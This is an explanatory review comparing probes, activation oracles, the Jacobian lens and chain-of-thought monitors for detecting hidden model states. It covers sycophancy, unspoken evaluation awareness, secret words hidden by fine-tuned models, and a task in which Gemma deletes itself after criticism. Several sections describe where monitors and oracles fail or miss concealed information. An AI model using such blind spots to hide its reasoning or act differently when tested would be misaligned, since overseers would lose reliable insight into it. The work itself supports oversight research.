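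### The nine reasoning tasks

Ivanova and colleagues designed the tasks to encourage methods that can find out more than someone could learn by reading the model's written reasoning. Most of the tasks use Qwen3-32B, and one uses Gemma 3 27B.

Ivanova and colleagues labelled passages by whether the reasoning was about to end. A model's output is partly random, so one continuation is weak evidence about the state that produced it. They therefore cut each passage short and had the model continue it 50 times. A passage counted as positive if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the continuations, and as negative if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded the rest. They also balanced positives and negatives within each 500-token band of length, because longer passages are more likely to be near the end of the reasoning.

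The study tested linear probes, attention-pooled probes and SAE probes, along with two methods that use only the text. The first is a word-frequency classifier, a logistic regression on how often each word occurs, with rare words counting for more. It trains on the same labelled examples as the probes. The second uses versions of GPT-5.2 as monitors, which read the written reasoning and are given a description of the task and at most a handful of examples. Unlike explainers, the monitors don't read activations, so a probe that outperforms them might still do worse than an explainer.

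The table gives the main results. Scores are g-mean² unless marked otherwise, and random guessing scores 0.25. R² is the share of the variation that a method explains, so a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the reasoning end within 100 tokens? | On unfamiliar data, every probe had an AUC above 0.90 and the monitors fell below chance |
| Will Gemma, after repeated criticism, use a command to delete itself? | Linear and SAE probes did best, but AUCs were similar for probes and monitors |
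| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model later reports? | No method above 0.48 on familiar data; all near chance on unfamiliar data |
| Did the user's stated opinion change the answer? | Best monitor 0.825 and linear probe 0.809 on familiar data; both fell to chance on unfamiliar data |
| Did a "Stanford professor's" opinion change the answer? | Monitors 0.77 and linear probe 0.66 on familiar data; attention-pooled probe best on unfamiliar data, at 0.67 |
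| Is this an unusual answer for the model? | Best method about 0.51 on familiar data; most near chance on unfamiliar data |
| Is this reasoning longer or shorter than usual? | Monitors did best, and the attention-pooled probe did about as well as the strong ones |
| How undecided is the model partway through? | R² of 0.42 for the attention-pooled probe, 0.25 for the best monitor and below 0 for the linear probe; all below 0 on unfamiliar data |
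| Which sentences should a shortened version keep? | Tested with different methods, none of which did well |

Methods other than the monitors led on six of the nine tasks. Their largest lead was in predicting the end of the reasoning, where the monitors failed partly because of their thresholds. On unfamiliar data, the monitors that gave a confidence score flagged 93% of the test passages, although only half were positive. Even if such a monitor caught every positive, it would also flag 86% of the negatives, so its g-mean² could not exceed 0.14. A better threshold would have helped, but even on familiar data the monitors ranked passages far less accurately than the probes, which scored 0.90.

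The word-frequency classifier also beat the monitors on this task using the same text, so the written reasoning must contain usable signs that it is about to end. GPT-5.2 probably missed them because it hadn't had thousands of labelled passages to learn from. Ivanova and colleagues interpret their results as a whole in much the same way. They say the trained methods have a natural advantage that requires collecting data, and that this lead doesn't make them better monitors in general.

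The table also shows that the usefulness of an oracle that matches a linear probe depends on the task. Such an oracle would be an excellent detector on the end-of-reasoning task but useless for estimating how undecided the model is. The linear probe did worse than a constant guess at that estimate, while the best probe, which used attention pooling, explained 42% of the variation.

The advantage of the trained methods has also become less clear as the project has developed. An early version with five tasks, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, reported strong results for methods trained on task-specific data and poor generalisation for everything else. The later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added monitors with optimised prompts and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. It found that narrow classifiers, the agent and the monitors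 each perform best on different tasks.

The researchers also combined all the methods, using familiar data to select among them and unfamiliar data to score the result. The combination beat human reviewers on six of seven tasks, which is a modest achievement because the reviewers were often no better than chance.

### The dispute over sycophancy

Sycophancy is the only property in this group for which two teams have published conflicting scores for the same kind of oracle. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, collected moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B reliably switches from answer A to answer B when the user hints at a preference. Its reasoning then justifies B without mentioning the user.

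The oracle received activations from the model's whole reply and had to tell the two kinds of reply apart. Its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe on the same activations. The summary at the top of the post gives the oracle's AUC as about 0.55, but the main text reports that figure for a different test, predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B.

Bauer and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.83 for the original oracle and attributed the earlier near-chance result largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". But the earlier figures were already AUCs. If they were computed from the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits, this tendency would not have lowered them, because it doesn't change how the examples are ranked.

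The explanation can still work if the scores came from the words of the answer. With only two possible scores, many pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half a win. The formula then simplifies to:

AUC = (true-positive rate + true-negative rate) / 2

An oracle that always answers "No" gets 0.5 by this formula, whatever its logits contain. One that answers "Yes" to three of ten sycophantic replies and one of ten non-sycophantic replies gets (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.60. Jakkli and colleagues don't report which kind of score they used, so it's unclear whether a tendency to answer "No" explains their result.

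The two experiments also differ in other ways.

| | Jakkli and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
| Source of dilemmas | Scruples (Reddit posts) | Scruples (Reddit posts) |
| Test set | 10 prompts with a hint, 10 without | size not reported |
| Activations | whole reply | written reasoning |
| Oracle's AUC | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Probe's AUC | 0.77, on its own training data | not reported |

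The small test set may matter most. With one reply for each of 20 prompts, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.25. The true value could be anywhere from 0.35, worse than guessing, to 0.85, as good as Bauer and colleagues' result. The two figures are therefore compatible even without accounting for the difference in model size.

The probe's score of 0.77 is no more reliable. Jakkli and colleagues warn that it is probably an overestimate, because they tested the probe on its training examples. It is also oddly low for a training score on 20 examples, so the probe must have had strong limits on its weights or many more examples, such as one per token.

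The labels are a further weakness, because every hinted reply ends in B and every other reply ends in A. A probe could learn to detect the verdict without detecting the user's influence. Ivanova and colleagues avoid this in their own sycophancy task by having the user favour each answer in turn. Their linear probe scored 0.809 on 1,937 replies to 55 dilemmas that were not in its training data. Ignoring a correction for replies that would have agreed with the user anyway, that score requires true-positive and true-negative rates of about 90% each. This result is much better evidence for probes than the 0.77.

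Even this probe may not be detecting sycophancy itself. Ivanova and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning, made it answer, and measured how evenly its probability was spread over the options. A baseline using only this measure of indecision had an AUC of 0.83, the same as Bauer and colleagues reported for the oracle. Users sway a model more easily when it is undecided, so a detector of indecision can score well without detecting the user's influence.

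Bauer and colleagues have not persuaded Jakkli and colleagues, whose later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, still reports that the oracle cannot reliably distinguish the sycophantic replies. A test with several hundred prompts, logit scores and a probe scored on new examples would probably settle the disagreement. On present evidence, the oracle detects sycophancy somewhere between very poorly and fairly well, and there is no sign that it does better than a probe.

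### When a tie is to be expected

If a property is linearly readable, a tie is about the best an explainer can do. Suppose the activations of positive and negative examples form two clouds with the same bell-curve spread, one shifted relative to the other. The best possible ranking then comes from a weighted sum of the entries, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If all entries vary equally and independently, the formula gives the same direction as the difference of class means.

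No other function of the activation, however complicated, can do better than the probe. If the two classes' scores are two standard deviations apart, for instance, the AUC is 0.92. The remaining errors occur where the classes overlap, and there an explainer with billions of parameters has no more information than the probe.

Real activations don't follow this pattern exactly, but they often seem close enough. For example, when Mishra and colleagues tried to detect wrong medical answers, small neural networks gave no meaningful gain over linear probes. For an explainer to match a probe, the probe must also have enough labels to find a good direction, and the explainer must be trained well enough to use the same information.

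An explainer could outperform a linear probe if the property depends on a combination of facts. Suppose one entry of an activation is +1 when the user thinks the person who wrote a post is in the wrong and −1 when the user doesn't, and another entry encodes the model's verdict in the same way. The model agrees with the user in the cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and disagrees in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum of the entries gives the two cases of agreement opposite scores, and likewise the two cases of disagreement, so its AUC is 0.5.

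Multiplying the entries separates the cases perfectly, and both an explainer and a small neural network could learn to do that. If an explainer beat a linear probe here, the result would show that non-linear methods help, but not that using words does. The model might also compute the agreement in a later layer and store it along a dedicated direction, in which case a linear probe on that layer would be enough.

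An explainer may also have an advantage when the information is spread over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received one activation and 2.10 when it received 50. A probe that reads only the last token would be at a disadvantage here, but an attention-pooled probe can also use all 50 activations.

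An explainer probably has its best chance of outperforming a probe when labels are scarce, because it can already interpret activations in general, while a probe learns only from its labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave their oracles activations from prompts containing only a person's name and asked for facts such as that person's favourite food. The researchers could not train a probe for comparison, because often only three to five people shared a given answer.

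The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Linear probes reached 25% in an earlier study that used a related dataset with enough examples to train them. The datasets differ too much to rank the tools, but the oracles gave some correct answers where nobody could have trained a probe.

### How an explainer can fall below a probe

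An explainer can also fail to report information that it has. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at finding "leaf".

The effect was clearest for models that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on this game:

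| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The replies often contained hints, which partly explains why these scores are much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for their version of the game.

A linear probe on the failing oracle's later activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training from a group of middle layers, the probability of the right word partly recovered. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because the word left a trace in every activation it trained on but was hardly ever the correct answer.

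Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes directly on the activations of the secret-word models, and these probes were nearly perfect. This result overstates how well the probes work, because activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising which model an activation came from. The blind spot matters to auditors in practice because training an oracle on a suspect model can make the oracle worse at finding information hidden in that model.

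Natural language autoencoders have a different handicap as classifiers. A probe learns to separate two classes, but nothing in an autoencoder's training requires its description to rule out a similar alternative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this on one publicly released tool. It treats the tool's description of an activation as the true one, then compares it with rival descriptions by how closely the tool's reconstructor can recover the activation from each.

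The reconstructor chose the true description over descriptions taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was fluent and differed only in a single false claim, it chose the true description 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is not clearly better than guessing. A human reader would probably do no better, because a person's choice, unlike the reconstructor's, cannot be checked against the real activation.

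Classification often depends on such a difference, for example whether a model believes the claim it is making. A probe is trained directly on that difference using labelled examples, which may be part of why linear probes classified activations better than Chalnev's similar tool did.

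## Detection without labels and on unfamiliar data

Explainers have a better chance of outperforming probes when no labelled examples exist, because the probes must learn from substitute labels. An explainer might also work better on unfamiliar data, because it has learned from a much wider range of activations than any single probe.

Detection without labels is awkward to test, because scoring it still requires labels. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark evaluations with a section sign, which provides labels for one hidden state, evaluation awareness. They tried linear probes, an activation oracle and a newer tool called the Jacobian lens on that model's activations. None was good enough to rely on. The median AUC for the best version of each was 0.717 for the lens, 0.661 for the probes and 0.632 for the oracle.

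### A label for unspoken awareness

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. When such remarks become rarer, either the model recognises fewer tests or it has stopped mentioning them. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute that suggest the model has stopped mentioning them. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

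Earlier model organisms don't provide the labels needed to study this. A model with a secret word has the same secret in every conversation, so no prompts can serve as negatives. An organism by Hua and colleagues comes closer, adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code when it treats a task as an evaluation. However, this works only for coding, and its training taught it to treat any contact with one fictional company as an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that would work in any subject and rely on the cues it already detected before any special training.

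They started with Qwen3.5-27B and trained it in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents, such as blog posts and academic papers, about a fictional company whose "X100" models add a section sign to a reply whenever they believe they are under evaluation. Qwen learned the rule by training on these documents as ordinary text.
2. The model now used the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was facing a test. The researchers collected benchmark replies with the sign and ordinary conversations without it, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro cut the remarks about tests and the sign from the reasoning. They trained the model on 5,000 of these edited replies.
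3. They then used 31,644 pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the edited version to a worse one. In half of the pairs, the worse reply also got the sign wrong, by leaving it out on a benchmark question or adding it to an ordinary conversation.

In the main tests, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) also tells the model that it is an X100.

This training rewards the sign on benchmark questions, so the sign could have come to mark only exam-style formatting, but it depends on both the question's format and what the model has read about its situation. The sign initially appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. The MMLU rate fell to 0.1% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, and the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt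 stated that it was.

The link did not hold on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Even when the prompt announced an evaluation, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of runs on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks. The model also still voiced its awareness at times, remarking on the test-like nature of 17% of the MMLU questions that the researchers checked, compared with 34.5% before training. Still, the sign provides a label for what the model recognised in each prompt, which earlier work lacked. The sign is mostly consistent across repeated replies to the same prompt, so the researchers needed only one reply per prompt.

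### The Jacobian lens

A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the vector from its final layer by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, an older tool, applies this matrix directly to an activation from an earlier layer. It often produces nonsense there, because the model represents information differently in different layers. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first translates the activation into the form used by the final layer. The translation is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, which records how much a small change in each entry of the activation changes each entry of the final vectors at the same token and later ones. The researchers average these slopes over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

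J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, W_U is the model's own output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The lens averages slopes over many contexts because those from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with what the model is doing in that prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

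The lens needs no labelled examples of the target, but someone has to choose which words to look for. Donnelly and colleagues compiled one list of words related to evaluation and another related to deployment, then added up the probabilities the lens gave to the words in each list. One of their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the evaluation total to the deployment total. If the totals were 0.03 for evaluation and 0.005 for deployment, the score would be ln(0.03/0.005), or about 1.8.

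### Three tools on the same activations

The researchers built all the tools on the original Qwen model, so none of them had learned what the section sign meant. Of the ten probes they tried, four used pairs of explicit statements about who the model is talking to. The other six used the original model's written reasoning, which another language model had labelled for remarks about being tested, as a substitute for awareness that the model doesn't express.

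The oracle received one activation at a time and had to classify it as evaluation or deployment. The researchers tried 18 versions, combining three layers, two ways of asking for the answer, and three ways of scoring it (one for each order of the two options, and the average of both). For the lens, they tried 22 scores.

They tested the tools on four collections of prompts. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and BBH contains reasoning puzzles. EvalAwareBench contains harmful requests with added cues that may reveal a test, and Triggers contains harmful agent tasks edited to include hints of a test environment. The table gives AUCs at the last token before the model starts to reason, where each tool did best. The final column gives results for the same oracle question with the weights added by the oracle's training switched off, which turns the oracle back into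 the original Qwen model.

| Test set | Replies with the sign | Best probe | Best lens score | Best oracle version | Oracle training switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.8% | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH | 63.2% | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

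The probe is far ahead of the oracle on WildChat but far behind it on EvalAwareBench, a reversal that the medians obscure. Neither gap is likely to be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals are well apart in both cases. The reversal may occur because the probe learned from remarks that often concern exam-like questions, which stand out among ordinary conversations. In EvalAwareBench, every prompt is a harmful request, and the cues vary in subtler ways. If so, the oracle's broader training did help on the prompts least like the probe's training data.

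BBH deserves little weight because a tool can score well on it just by detecting the type of puzzle. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than any of the tools. On the three remaining sets, the mean AUC is 0.66 for the lens, 0.61 for the probe and 0.59 for the oracle, but the oracle has a higher median than the probe (0.562 versus 0.527). With so few test sets, the order of those two depends on whether one uses the mean or the median.

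All three headline figures are also somewhat optimistic. Donnelly and colleagues chose each probe's layer fairly, using separate data from the original model, but they picked the best probe (of ten), lens score (of 22) and oracle version (of 18) by their results on these same test sets. Someone without labels could not do this. The choice can matter a great deal. A lens score labeled "Anthropic" had a median of only 0.531, and the weakest of the six probes based on written reasoning had a median of 0.477.

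As a control, the researchers tested the oracle without its special training. With the best of the same 18 versions, its median was 0.580, so the training added only about 0.05.

In the table's last column, the AUC of 0.294 on EvalAwareBench means that a prompt with the sign scored lower than one without it in about 71% of pairs. Reversing the answer would give 0.706, about the same as the trained oracle. The version in that column would have a median of 0.638 if its answers were reversed on all four sets, slightly above the oracle's 0.632. On this question, training the oracle seems to have mainly corrected the direction of the answer and added little new information. The correction is still useful, because a user without labels would not know to reverse the answer.

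Even the best result, an AUC of 0.717, is weak for practical use. If the scores for prompts with and without the sign follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch about 32% of the positives when set to flag 10% of the negatives, and about 6% when set to flag 1%.

The comparison doesn't show how much information the activations contain, because no tool was trained on the sign itself. A probe trained on some of the labelled prompts and tested on the rest would better show how accurate detection could be. If it did well, the other tools would be missing a signal in the activations, whereas a poor result might mean that the activations at that token don't yet represent whether the model is facing a test.

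Newer explainers might also do better. The oracle in the comparison read one layer at a time, while the improved oracles of Bauer and colleagues read five neighbouring layers and were trained on better questions. The comparison also left out natural language autoencoders, which helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where probes transfer and where they fail

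The four probes built from explicit statements failed most clearly. Their medians were between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four were below 0.5 on WildChat. Their training prompts tell the model who it is talking to, so the probes may have learned to detect that information rather than the model's own judgement. One of them scored 0.931 on BBH at the last token before the reasoning but 0.427 at the first token of the reasoning. Someone without labels could not have known which position to use.

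Adding the same probe's direction to the activations raised the share of WildChat replies with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it cut the share to 0.9%. Yet the probe's AUC on WildChat was only 0.477. The later layers evidently respond to a large push along this direction, but the ordinary variation along it between conversations must come mostly from other things. Showing that a direction controls a behaviour therefore does not show that it can be used to detect that behaviour.

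A probe's high scores on familiar benchmarks are weak evidence of how well it will transfer to unfamiliar data. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes that detect hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in quantized models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save memory. The probes had AUCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the AUC by at most 0.01.

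The HaluEval-QA result is less impressive than it looks, because a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention over the text scored 0.866 to 0.941 on the same task. The first layer comes too early in processing to do much fact-checking, so much of the difference between the true and hallucinated answers probably lies in surface features such as length or wording. A probe that relies on these features could do badly on hallucinations that lack them.

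Probes can also transfer well. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trains probes only on plain Hindi or plain English, then tests them on Hinglish, which mixes the two languages in the same sentence. At the last token of the answer, AUCs ranged from 0.924 to 0.991 across three models. Probes trained on Hindi did better than those trained on English for every model at both token positions tested.

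In the Hinglish experiment, the language changed, but the probe still had to distinguish true from false answers. For the evaluation-awareness probes, the target changed from an explicit statement or written remark to the model's unstated recognition that it was being evaluated. A change of target seems harder for probes to handle, although a change of text alone can also greatly reduce their performance. On the reasoning tasks of Ivanova and colleagues, for instance, the performance of several probes fell to chance on unfamiliar data.

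Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by making new data look like the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question and a prefilled answer after each agent's action, so that a probe trained mainly on false answers in conversations again had to judge whether an answer was true. The probes' high scores on sabotage are good evidence that this works. It would be harder to do for evaluation awareness, because asking the model about it brings up the subject.

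### Blind spots in activation oracles

An oracle's accuracy also depends on its training data. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a model with a secret word were especially bad at naming that word, and their answers were often not even close. In the clearest case, these oracles were right only 51% of the time, even counting close associates of the word as correct, compared with 99% for an oracle trained on the original model.

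A comparison with the original model shows, without a trained probe, that the word was still present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva averaged each secret-word model's activations, subtracted the original model's average on the same kind of prompt, and applied the logit lens to the difference. The secret word ranked near the top of the vocabulary when the model was giving helpful hints, but it was much harder to find when the model refused to discuss the secret or answered an unrelated request.

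Probes had shown that the oracle's later activations still contained information about the word, even though the oracle did not name it. To find where the answer went wrong, the researchers tracked the word's rank through the oracle's layers. The rank was close to normal at first, then fell sharply in the later layers. An oracle with a blind spot was also often confident in the wrong word, so an investigator could not detect the failure by looking for low-confidence answers.

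Removing the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the right word, while removing it from earlier layers did not help. The second result is less informative because the earlier layers could not act on the activation, which enters the oracle at layer 18 in this set-up rather than at layer 1 as in Karvonen and colleagues' design. The test still shows that the fault lies in what the oracle learned to do with the activation.

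Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to hide two words, "leaf" and "moon", and gave its activations to oracles that had each trained on a model hiding only one of them. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Both words were hidden in the same model, so the difference must come from the oracles. This fits the explanation that each oracle learned to ignore the word present throughout its training.

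This failure matters especially when there are no labels. Bersia and Gaintseva could measure it because they had chosen the secret words. An auditor examining a real suspect model would not know the secret, and would get a confident answer about something else. A hidden goal that affects a model in every conversation would resemble the secret word in this respect, though nobody has shown that oracles miss goals in the same way. The experiments cover five words and one 8-billion-parameter model. For models trained to refuse questions about their secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

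The obvious precaution is to train the oracle on the original model, before the suspect training. Donnelly and colleagues did this, and their oracle still did poorly, so this kind of blind spot doesn't explain their result.

### Single neurons as detectors

A detector can work without labels or a trained explainer. Each layer of a language model has many thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the current vector, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. If someone could find a neuron that responds to harmful text, its value would serve as a detector with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes it.

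Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that such neurons make more sense if one looks at both what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

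The companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons as detectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects the neurons using the passages that activate each one most strongly, an automatic description of it, and the words the Jacobian lens gives for its output. This requires a description of the target but no labelled examples or new training.

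The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are a reasonable first detector for someone who has no labels. They could also flag passages for people to label, and those labels could be used to train a better classifier. However, harmful text is fairly easy to detect because its wording often makes it obvious. Neurons might do much worse on something like unspoken evaluation awareness, where even the best of Donnelly and colleagues' tools did little better than guessing on some test sets.

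## Whether a tool reads the model's state or the nearby text

An explainer can give a correct answer without reading the model's state. Suppose an activation oracle answers that a model working on a modular arithmetic problem is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected the uncertainty, or it may only have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the activation and guessed that the model was uncertain.

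A tool can recover the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. This is possible because an activation contains a lot of information about earlier words, which the model needs to predict the next one. An investigator usually has the text already, so such an answer adds nothing that an ordinary language model couldn't have found by reading the text.

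An explainer can also answer from its own knowledge. For example, it can name a country's currency whether or not the target model contains that information.

### Why training encourages text inversion

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles mostly on examples from the nearby-text task, which an oracle can do well only by learning to recover text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* points out that text inversion is a risk for any tool that reads activations. This training makes it a more likely failure for an oracle than for a sparse autoencoder.

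Natural language autoencoders have a similar incentive. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's earlier layers, so it could compute nearly the same activation from a description that repeated the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion and find some evidence of it: descriptions occasionally quote sentences from the input word for word. Descriptions cannot repeat the whole input because they are under 500 tokens, shorter than the training passages. The researchers suggest that describing the model's processing may be a better use of this limited space, but they accept that copying could increase with enough training.

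### Tests that a text reader can pass

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier successes had required activations. They used the six kinds of factual question on which Pan and colleagues had compared their decoder with probes. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B the original text and the question, but no activations. It was right 64% of the time, the same as a decoder trained by Pan and colleagues' method. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model was right 68% of the time and the decoder 61%.

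These scores show that the questions can be answered without activations, but they don't show how the decoder answered them. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, and had Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. Averaged over the six kinds of question, Llama was right 64% of the time, compared with 61% for the decoder reading activations from the same layer. Rebuilding the text is enough to explain the decoder's success on these questions, although the decoder may have worked in some other way.

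Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all the tests they used to track their autoencoders during training. They use the tests to compare versions of their own tool, and don't present them as evidence that no other method could do the same.

### Controlled tests of an activation oracle

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli and colleagues) describes several experiments designed so that the nearby text would not reveal the answer. One was the sycophancy test, and another used 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one version contained everything the model needed, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other left something out, for example by giving only the pool's area.

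They collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that don't indicate whether the problem is complete. They then copied each phrase from the reasoning about a complete problem into the reasoning about its incomplete partner. The oracle received activations for the same words in both cases, but the model was working on a different problem in each case. The table shows how often the oracle answered that information was missing.

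| Problem | Phrase the oracle was tested on | "Information is missing" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | the model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | the model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete problem | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. Changing the words while keeping the same incomplete problem shifted its answers by 21 percentage points. According to the post's main text, the oracle never correctly identified what was missing, though the summary lists one success.

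This is good evidence that the oracle relied on the words, but it doesn't prove that the activations contained more useful information. A phrase copied from a complete problem might produce activations with little trace of the missing information. A probe trained to separate the two sets of activations would help settle this.

In a test of arithmetic, the model had to answer without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number from the activations just before the answer. The oracle gave the same few numbers, mostly 10 and 12, whatever the problem. The model may not yet have computed an answer to the harder problems, but that is unlikely to explain why the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues add that the right number may have been among the oracle's next most likely answers, which they did not check.

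They also studied backtracking, where a reasoning model stops and reconsiders. They collected 2,300 such moments and asked the oracle what caused each one, giving it activations from only a few tokens, such as the end of a sentence and the word "Wait". About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. Removing cases where a language model could have answered from the preceding text left about 100 answers, or 4% to 5% of the total.

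A language model that saw only the few tokens whose activations the oracle read answered none of 181 questions correctly. It answered 51 correctly when it also saw the user's prompt. The oracle therefore got information from the activations that those tokens alone did not provide, but some of it evidently came from elsewhere in the text.

Editing the reasoning gave a more direct test. In one case, the model used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. Jakkli and colleagues rewrote the passage so that the model checked the last digit instead. They left the tokens the oracle was tested on unchanged, so an oracle that read only those tokens would have given the same answer. But the oracle's new answer was that the model was uncertain "beyond the last digit".

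The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of the 15 edited passages, left it unchanged in 5, and changed it to something wrong in 2. In all 8 successes, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tested tokens, so an oracle that only recovered the previous sentence would have produced them too. The edits kept the tested tokens the same but could not do so for the previous sentence, because it often contained the reason for the backtracking.

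To test the oracle's own knowledge, Jakkli and colleagues used topics that Qwen models censor, such as the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. They asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information, first with activations and then without them. Across three topics, the oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and seven of nine without. An ordinary Qwen model that read the conversation detected it in five.

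These nine attempts show that a good answer here is no evidence that the oracle read the activations, but they are too few to show that removing the activations helps. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the censored facts, and its training on questions about hidden instructions seems to have made it more likely to discuss them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later conference version, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

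### What the oracle detected beyond the text

Some results were positive. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model by adding a direction for "pirate" to its activations. At a low strength, the model's reply about its day seemed ordinary, and a language model given the reply detected no change. The oracle described the steered model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The reply didn't mention the sea, so text inversion cannot explain the oracle's answer. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that an oracle can detect a change in the activations before it is visible in the output.

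The oracle also did better when it could choose among four possible reasons for backtracking. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the tested tokens. With 15 questions, that is ten right answers against seven, a difference that could easily be luck. Guessing would give 25%, so if the language model reached 47% from little more than the word "Wait", the wording of the options may have helped it.

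The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens better than a text-only model did, particularly the earlier ones. This means it can read activations, but the same ability makes text inversion possible.

The backtracking test of Bauer and colleagues gives a somewhat stronger result. With about 20 activations, the original oracle explained the cause as well as Qwen3-8B itself did with the full text, and with 50 it did better. But the oracle, unlike Qwen, was specially trained for such questions.

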